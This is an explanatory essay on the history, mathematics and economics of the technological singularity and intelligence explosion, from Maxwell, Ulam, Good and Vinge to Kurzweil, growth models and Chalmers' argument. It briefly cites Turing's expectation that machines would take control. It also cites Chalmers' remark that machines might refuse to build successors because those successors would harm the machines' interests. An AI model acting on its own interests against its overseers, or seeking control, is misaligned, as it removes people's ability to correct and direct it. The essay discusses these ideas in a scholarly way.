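# The technological singularity: what it means, and how human and machine abilities are compared

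## Where the idea of a technological singularity came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point after which human life would no longer follow familiar patterns. Writers disagree about what would cause it. Some point to technical progress as a whole continuing to speed up, and others to machines that design successively better machines. A third group emphasizes that nobody today can foresee what will happen once minds greater than human ones exist. Each of these ideas has its own history, and writers attached the word "singularity" to them at different times between the 1950s and the 2000s.

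### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving as regularly as it does elsewhere. The usual example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero from above and is undefined at zero. A function can also have a singularity without becoming infinite. The graph of the absolute value of x is a V, smooth everywhere except at the tip, which is a singularity because the graph has no single slope there. In physics, the best-known singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity yield infinite density and stop giving usable answers. It is distinct from the event horizon, the surface around a black hole from inside which no light escapes, so that an outside observer cannot see past it. People use both images in writing about AI and often confuse them.

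The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did more than anyone to establish the technological sense of the word "singularity". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he chose the word for its meanings in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, it refers to a place where some regularity is lost, though nothing there need become infinite. In physics, it refers to a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg complained in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that many people nonetheless assume the idea requires some quantity to reach infinity, and so dismiss it as physically impossible. Of the nine meanings of the term he collected, only one involves infinite progress, and he found few people, if any, who think that one plausible.

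The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already applied the mathematical term to human affairs in *Essay on Determinism and Free Will*, a talk he gave in Cambridge in February 1873. He called a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state alters its future only by an infinitely small amount. In an unstable system, such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time, so prediction fails unless we know the present exactly. Maxwell's examples were a rock balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, and a word that sets the world fighting. He thought that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of such moments, but that they are isolated and take up no appreciable part of a life, so much of human conduct stays predictable, especially in crowds. Maxwell's singular points resemble the technological singularity in that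 prediction fails at them, but they recur, whereas the technological singularity would be one event in the history of the species.

### Butler, Adams and Turing

The idea that machines might overtake people predates Maxwell's talk. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines" by the English writer Samuel Butler. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes its main passage. Butler argued that people were gradually improving machines, giving them more power every day to regulate themselves. He thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity, and that "in the course of ages" humans would become the inferior race. He proposed destroying every machine immediately.

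The American historian Henry Adams predicted accelerating progress without reference to intelligent machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount how Adams started in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. By 1909 he had extended the law to thought, and he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. He was in effect describing a mathematical singularity, since the curve would become vertical at a definite date.

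The computer pioneer Alan Turing brought the two halves closer together. In 1951 he argued that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives his reasons: the machines would not die, and they could talk with one another to sharpen their wits. Turing concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing considered keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He thought that even then humans as a species should "feel greatly humbled". In these passages, Turing did not describe a machine that redesigns machines.

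### Ulam's report of a conversation

The use of the word "singularity" for this idea goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and electronic computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

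That sentence is the only record of the talk. Ulam gave no date for it and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Later writers, including Transpolitica, print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, though Ulam did not claim that they were. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The passage is about technology and the way people live, and it does not mention thinking machines.

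Von Neumann discussed machines that build machines separately, in lectures of 1949 that Muehlhauser quotes. He argued that automata below a certain critical size can produce only automata simpler than themselves. Above that size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Ulam's sentence does not connect this argument with the word "singularity".

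"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it does not even tend to infinity. Ulam and von Neumann both knew the term well, but it is unclear whether Ulam intended the allusion.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the self-improving machine central to the idea. Muehlhauser records an early outline from 1959, in which Good wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good wrote that this might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

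The most widely quoted version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", a feedback loop that leaves human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". People who repeat this line often omit Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

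Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess about its design has held up better. Much of his paper concerns how memory and meaning might arise from groups of nerve cells, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, but declined to guess on what principles. That remark already implies a limit to prediction, although Good made little of it. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, another writer in Muehlhauser's timeline, stated more firmly that a merely intelligent man was unlikely to be able to predict what an ultraintelligent device would do to the world.

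### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and left in 2000 to become a full-time writer, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry lists no earlier printed use of the term in this sense and reproduces the column's central passage. "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," Vinge wrote. He compared this turning point in history to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", because people would no longer be able to understand the world. He was writing partly as a novelist. In his view, any realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war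 in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

In the column Vinge did not much care what the greater intelligences would be made of. Whether the work was "cast in silicon or DNA" would have little effect on the result. Ten years later he spelled out the possibilities. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

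- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely the easier way. Later readers have tended to forget this. For example, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), quotes the 1983 phrase about greater intelligences and takes it to mean superintelligent AI.

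Vinge also gave dates, writing, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He was this specific because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described what would happen if it failed. He thought that if single nerve cells compute far more than most people suppose, the machines of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work it needed, leaving a golden age of powerful devices but no further progress after it.

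Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why the change would be sudden. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would speed up progress again, partly by creating still more intelligent minds. Vinge did not expect governments to stop this, because he thought every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else made the advance first.

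In the same paper, Vinge placed Ulam's sentence and Good's definition one after the other, as most later histories have done, but he thought they made different claims. Von Neumann, he wrote, seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", whereas Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He repeated the distinction in a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He agreed with von Neumann that progress could become so advanced that the situation was unknowable, but in his own version this happens because technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

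Sandberg is right that Vinge's essay uses "singularity" in several senses. It opens with accelerating progress as the central feature of the century, then describes a runaway process in which machines make better machines, and calls the result a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded".

### Kurzweil and the three schools

In a 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, Marc Stiegler presented the Singularity as the time when change comes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. This is closer to Ulam's idea than to Vinge's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass audience with his best-selling book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He placed it in the mid-2040s, described it as a merging of human and artificial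 intelligence, and derived it from what he called the law of accelerating returns, a claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially. In 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker* introduced "the Singularity" as Kurzweil's own term for the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind. Singularity University, which has taught courses since 2008, broadened the meaning further. Transpolitica notes that the word there means roughly the kind of change that digital photography brought to film.

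The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to restore some order by sorting the people who used the word into three schools:

- **Accelerating Change** (Kurzweil): technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming.
- **Event Horizon** (Vinge): minds smarter than ours will make a future stranger than we can foresee.
- **Intelligence Explosion** (Good, and Yudkowsky himself): minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop.

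Yudkowsky argued that the three claims support one another in these modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends today's smooth curves to predict the year 2099 cannot also hold that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, or that progress will outpace those curves once faster minds take over. Yudkowsky called the Event Horizon the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge coined the word. Vinge's 1983 column does use it in that sense, but Ulam had used the word in print twenty-five years earlier, in a sentence about accelerating change.

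### Some terms from present-day AI

Most current arguments about the singularity concern language models. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and it can produce text, code and plans. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units loosely inspired by nerve cells. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and a computer then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to make the right answer more likely. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages adjust the weights further, for example by rewarding good answers, but the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

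An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a task with many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, and other software performs it and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. Klainerman reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company announced a solution in September 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks.

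## The singularity as accelerating progress

Some people equate the singularity with accelerating progress in technology as a whole. They argue that good tools help people make better tools, so technology improves faster and faster. On this view, superhuman machines would be one more product of a process that began long before computers and does not depend on any single invention.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

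Four years before his best-selling book, Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the position in an essay. The argument has five steps:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process builds on the methods that the stage before it produced.
2. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so do the "returns", such as speed and cost-effectiveness.
3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This second feedback makes the growth rate itself grow.
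4. Any one method, or "paradigm", improves exponentially only until it has exhausted its potential. Another then replaces it, and growth continues.
5. Technology is an evolutionary process that carries on from biological evolution, so the first four steps apply to it.

Kurzweil estimated that the time between fundamental changes of method was halving every decade. If progress runs at twice today's rate for the next ten years, four times for the ten after that, and so on, a century's worth of progress at today's rate takes 25 years, and the twenty-first century brings about 20,000 years' worth. Kurzweil gave both figures, and they depend entirely on the halving. There is no unit for measuring progress in this sense, and his evidence for the halving is a list of milestones running from primitive cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web.

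His evidence about computers is better, because speed and price are measurable. Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, starting with the calculators used in the 1890 US census. The points curved upward on a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. Five technologies produced this trend in turn, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth.

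Kurzweil also offered a small model of the trend. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that V is proportional to W and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Next he let spending on computers grow exponentially and made knowledge accumulate in proportion to spending times V. These equations yield double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The last formula in his derivation, however, has the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth than his equations imply. Sandberg noticed that, oddly, spending in the model follows a fixed path however much knowledge people gain. If knowledge raised spending, as the third step of the law suggests, W would become infinite at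 a definite date under the same equations.

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He used his curve to forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains around 2049. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, a little under $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations per second, some 240 times fewer than the forecast, though the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Computing power per dollar thus grew exponentially from Kurzweil's figure for 2000, doubling roughly every eighteen months, but the doubling time did not shrink to less than a year as he had predicted.

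Ray Kurzweil's best-known predictions are for 2029 and 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). By 2029, he expects AI to pass a demanding form of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges take it for a person. By 2045, his date for the Singularity, he expects people to have connected their brains to computers and multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold.

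In 2001 Kurzweil described the Singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when change looks like a rupture to the people living through it, although growth rates stay finite. Strictly, an exponential curve has no such phase, because it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Where it seems to turn vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Some faster kinds of growth do become vertical at a particular date, whatever the scale.

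### When growth reaches infinity

Let A be some measure of technological capability. A common way to describe feedback, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point, is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows, k is a positive constant, and r sets how strongly the present level of A affects that speed. If r = 0, A grows along a straight line. If r = 1, doubling A doubles its speed of growth, and A grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In this case, A exceeds every finite value by a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

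If k = 0.1 per year and A starts at 1, A reaches about 2.7 after ten years when r = 1. When r = 2, it reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half and 8 after eight and three-quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite at ten years.

The same reasoning covers any law of the form dA/dt = f(A), provided f stays positive. A small climb dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

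t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A becomes infinite at the finite time t* if and only if the integral converges. For f(A) = kA^r, the integral converges exactly when r is greater than 1.

This condition allows growth that outpaces every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, as in dA/dt = A log A. Relative to its size, A grows at the rate log A, which rises without limit. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A remains finite at every date. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, another double exponential. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. Squaring the logarithm in the equation is enough to make A infinite in finite time.

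Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg excerpts, he compared knowledge to a network. A network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the total. He saw no good theoretical reason for a power above 1, and he thought it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. According to *Singularity as Phase Transition* (2011), an appendix to his 2005 book derives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, and then dismisses it on similar grounds.

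Kurzweil's appeal to a finite world does not settle which kind of growth to expect, because a double exponential also outgrows any finite world, only a little later. Both kinds must stop somewhere, and their fit to events before that point would be a better reason to choose between them. Ord considers the A log A case a narrow one in smooth equations like these, because even a slight increase in the difficulty of finding new ideas could push growth out of it. He argues that such growth matters more in practice, but his argument concerns generation time, which belongs to the theory of the intelligence explosion.

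### A forecast for 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a finite-time singularity to real data. They used 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals in a limited space compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. The three suggested that people differ because they communicate and cooperate, and that a larger population might therefore master nature better and grow faster per head. In their equation the speed of growth is proportional to almost exactly the square of the population, so r is about 2. The solution is

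N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reports the same constants. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, with a statistical error of five and a half years either way. The three picked Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out. They did not expect an infinite population, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) stresses that they offered the date tongue in cheek.

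| Year | Years left | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 2023 | 3.87 | 46.9 billion | 8.1 billion |

The formula matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7 percent, but it failed within the next seventy years. It is about 8 percent too low for 1960 and more than three times too high for 2020. When the day came, somewhat more than eight billion people were alive.

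Writers differ about when the formula failed. Sandberg puts the break at about 1970, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* puts it in the late 1970s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, observes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. These statements are compatible because the total stayed close to the curve long after the feedback behind the curve had weakened. By the formula, population should have been growing by 3 percent a year in 1994, but it was growing by about 1.5 percent. The failure therefore appeared in the growth rate much earlier than in the total.

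Yakovenko repeated the analysis with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that a hyperbola with its singularity in 2030 fits population well, but only from 1700 to 2000. Growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, and after 2000 population dropped below the hyperbola. He now expects population to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030.

*A Compact Mathematical Model* applies the same kind of fit to world GDP from year 1 to 1973 and gets an even less useful date for infinite output, Saturday 23 July 2005.

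### Why population growth was hyperbolic

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism that Sandberg sets out in equations. More people have more ideas, and new ideas build on old ones, so the level of technology, A, grows at a speed proportional to A times the population, L. Kremer also assumed that population rises until each person has only enough to live on, so a given percentage rise in technology raises population by a fixed multiple of that percentage. Since technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to L, so is population's. The absolute speed of population growth is therefore proportional to L², and r = 2 follows from the economics instead of from curve-fitting.

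Kremer tested this against estimates covering the last million years and found that population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. This supports the idea that technology once sped up its own growth by increasing population. The idea also helps explain why the pattern ended, since more technology no longer meant proportionately more inventors once people used rising output to live better and had fewer children. Sandberg reports a more hopeful reading by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who argued that technology can keep accelerating after population stops accelerating because parents now invest more in each child.

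As Sandberg recounts, the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential curves, which matched the data better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The growth rate stayed roughly steady within each era and jumped between them. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to a few weeks. If Hanson is right, today's growth rate gives little warning of such a jump, and extending a smooth curve is the wrong way to look for one.

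### Tests on the modern economy

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, asked whether a sharp acceleration of growth was approaching. In the simulation Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant and technical change makes capital 10 percent more productive each year. Information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour easily enough that its share of income rises as its price falls. Growth then speeds up, even though innovation does not, because the fastest-improving part of the economy makes up a growing share of the whole.

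Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear in the data as such an economy approaches its singularity. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* summarizes them.

| What should happen | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent | It was rising, but would need about a century |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly |
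| The capital stock grows large relative to output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
| Information capital comes to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

By Hanson's count, four of the six tests were evidence against an economic singularity, and Nordhaus concluded that one was unlikely before 2100. The tests are useful because they specify in advance what to measure. But Nordhaus's data predate the spread of language models, and the century-long estimates extrapolate slow trends that machines could disrupt if they became better substitutes for labour.

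Spending on AI has since become enormous, though spending alone is weak evidence of accelerating progress. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates that AI investment accounted for 92 percent, 39 percent or almost none of US growth in 2025. The estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports, which GDP excludes. Computer equipment makes up roughly three-quarters of a data centre's cost, and US companies have much of it made in Asia.

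In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the boom. He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent by November 2026. With the accompanying stock market boom included, GDP was 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. These effects come from people and companies spending more. Accelerating progress requires workers to produce more per hour, and Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

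Over a longer period, however, growth in output per hour has slowed. According to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), by the US technology think tank ITIF, output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year afterwards. Growth at a constant percentage rate would be exponential, with r = 1, so growth at a falling rate is slower than exponential.

Some economists think AI has begun to raise productivity growth. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity, while firms spend time and money reorganizing, and later raises it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff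 paper, attribute the pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Even if AI is responsible, one good year only returns productivity growth to around its post-war pace, and a singularity of this kind would require the rate to keep rising. AI itself can improve much faster than firms adopt it, and GDP would be slow to reflect that progress.

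### Curves that flatten

Many things that grow exponentially for a while slow down later, and critics expect technology to do so too. The standard model is logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is a ceiling on A, set for example by how much there is to discover. When A is 1 percent of K, growth is only 1 percent slower than on a pure exponential, so it is almost impossible to estimate the ceiling from early data. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows, giving the curve its S shape. Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, placed the present near that midpoint and saw the singularity as the moment when change stops speeding up.

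Modis and Kurzweil reached opposite conclusions from the same data. According to Sandberg, Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe and of life from several sources, estimated how much complexity each had added, and found that an S-curve fitted best. Kurzweil replotted the list and saw the rate of change doubling every decade. Modis replied that the data points were not independent and that Kurzweil's method was faulty. Such lists are weak evidence for either conclusion. Sandberg warns that recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic, which alone would make history seem to accelerate, and that people easily choose milestones that suit their expectations. He also cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of the money spent, so exponentially rising budgets produce steady progress.

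Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argued in the fourth step of his law that a new paradigm takes over as the old one nears its limit, as had happened at least four times in computing. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain progress for a century or more. The past transitions in computing are decent evidence that engineers look for replacements when a technology stalls, but they do not guarantee that a replacement will exist or arrive soon enough to keep the doubling time from lengthening.

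Ord gives a more general reply, which also covers equations with a singularity. He compares hyperbolic growth to the early, exponential part of an S-curve. If the limit is many orders of magnitude higher, a hyperbola might hold for only a short time and still describe most of the growth. Li, Gao and colleagues note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that recent modellers of AI research treat the blow-up date as the point where their model breaks down. Sandberg draws a comparison with the theory of gravity, whose singularities mark the limits of the theory without discrediting it elsewhere.

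World population rose about tenfold between 1700 and 2000, and a hyperbola described the rise well. But demographers couldn't tell from the equation when it would stop working. They needed other evidence, above all falling birth rates. A forecaster who extends a curve of technological progress needs comparable evidence about what keeps the feedback going.

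## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion think feedback would sustain it: AI research is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI can do it, and every improvement in AI then improves the researchers as well. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for any use of AI to build its own successors, whether humans do most of the work or none of it. In that broad sense, it has already begun, because AI companies use their models to help write the code for new ones. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how much each generation adds to the next and how long each generation takes.

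### From one machine to the next

Good's argument breaks down into four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs further argument. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies it in *The Singularity* (2010). If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it can design a machine better than any that people can design, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

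The four steps leave open whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next, whether the machines build everything they can, and how long a generation lasts.

Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could say exactly which part they reject. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This is his version of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His three premises all assume that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban on the research, gets in the way:

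1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows, on the same assumption, that AI++ will arrive before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows for much slower progress than most enthusiasts expect. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

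To support premise 1, he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually simulate. Premise 2 relies on an "extendible method", his term for a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation alone is also not extendible, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

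### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 restates Good's feedback loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however many generations follow.

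Chalmers himself raises the possibility of shrinking gains. He replies that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also thinks the gains may well grow, because small differences in design ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above an average person's, but who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

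In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) argues that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it does not show what returns to expect after many rounds of improvement. He adds that it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are fair, and one anecdote could never establish a claim about dozens of future generations. The criticisms leave the thesis unproved but do not refute it, and measurements of AI research are now a better way to test it.

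### What could stop the loop

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He chose a narrow definition because the conclusion would be trivially true if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity.

Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others concern motivation. People might not want to build such machines, or governments might forbid it. The machines might also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would harm their interests. Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely thing to stop an explosion. Some people are now trying to stop one this way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher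 Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

Chalmers separately lists the ways the capacity itself might be missing. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, though he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it. Humans might also be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. Finally, machines might become extremely good at designing machines without becoming good at anything else that people care about.

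### Which abilities the argument needs

Good's definition asks for a machine that beats humans at everything, but steps 2 to 4 of his argument use only its ability to design machines. Chalmers makes this explicit in a version that avoids the word "intelligence" altogether. It uses two abilities, G and H. G might be programming, and H might be some form of scientific reasoning. The argument then needs three assumptions:

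- People can create systems with more of G than people have.
- An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- A large enough increase in G brings some increase in H.

The first two assumptions are enough for an explosion in G. A machine could therefore start the loop by surpassing people at AI research while remaining worse than them at diplomacy or comedy. In principle, it could even start below the human level in most respects, provided that it could improve itself. Only the conclusion that machines leave human intelligence behind involves superiority at everything, and it requires the third assumption to hold for every ability that matters.

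Chalmers offers one way to weaken the third assumption, which is that the machines that improve G need not be good at H themselves if they can build other machines that are. An excellent AI researcher with no talent for medicine might still know how to train a medical system.

This helps less where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one. Ord notes that much of the recent progress in AI comes from rewarding models on tasks where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that excels where no such check exists. An explosion in research ability could then produce machines far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others. Comparing such machines with people overall would require an agreed scale, which does not exist.

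### Doublings that add up to four years

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out how fast the loop might run. The simplest form of his idea, which both Chalmers and Ord retell, assumes that computers double in speed every two years as long as researchers work at human speed. Machines with the ability of human researchers then take over the work of designing computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so two years' worth of research takes them one year. The next doubling takes six months, then three, and the total is

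2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed, so speed exceeds every limit by the end of the fourth year. This is called a finite-time singularity.

Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a machine that thinks faster does not necessarily think better. Either could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other. If each generation were twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both become infinite in the same four years.

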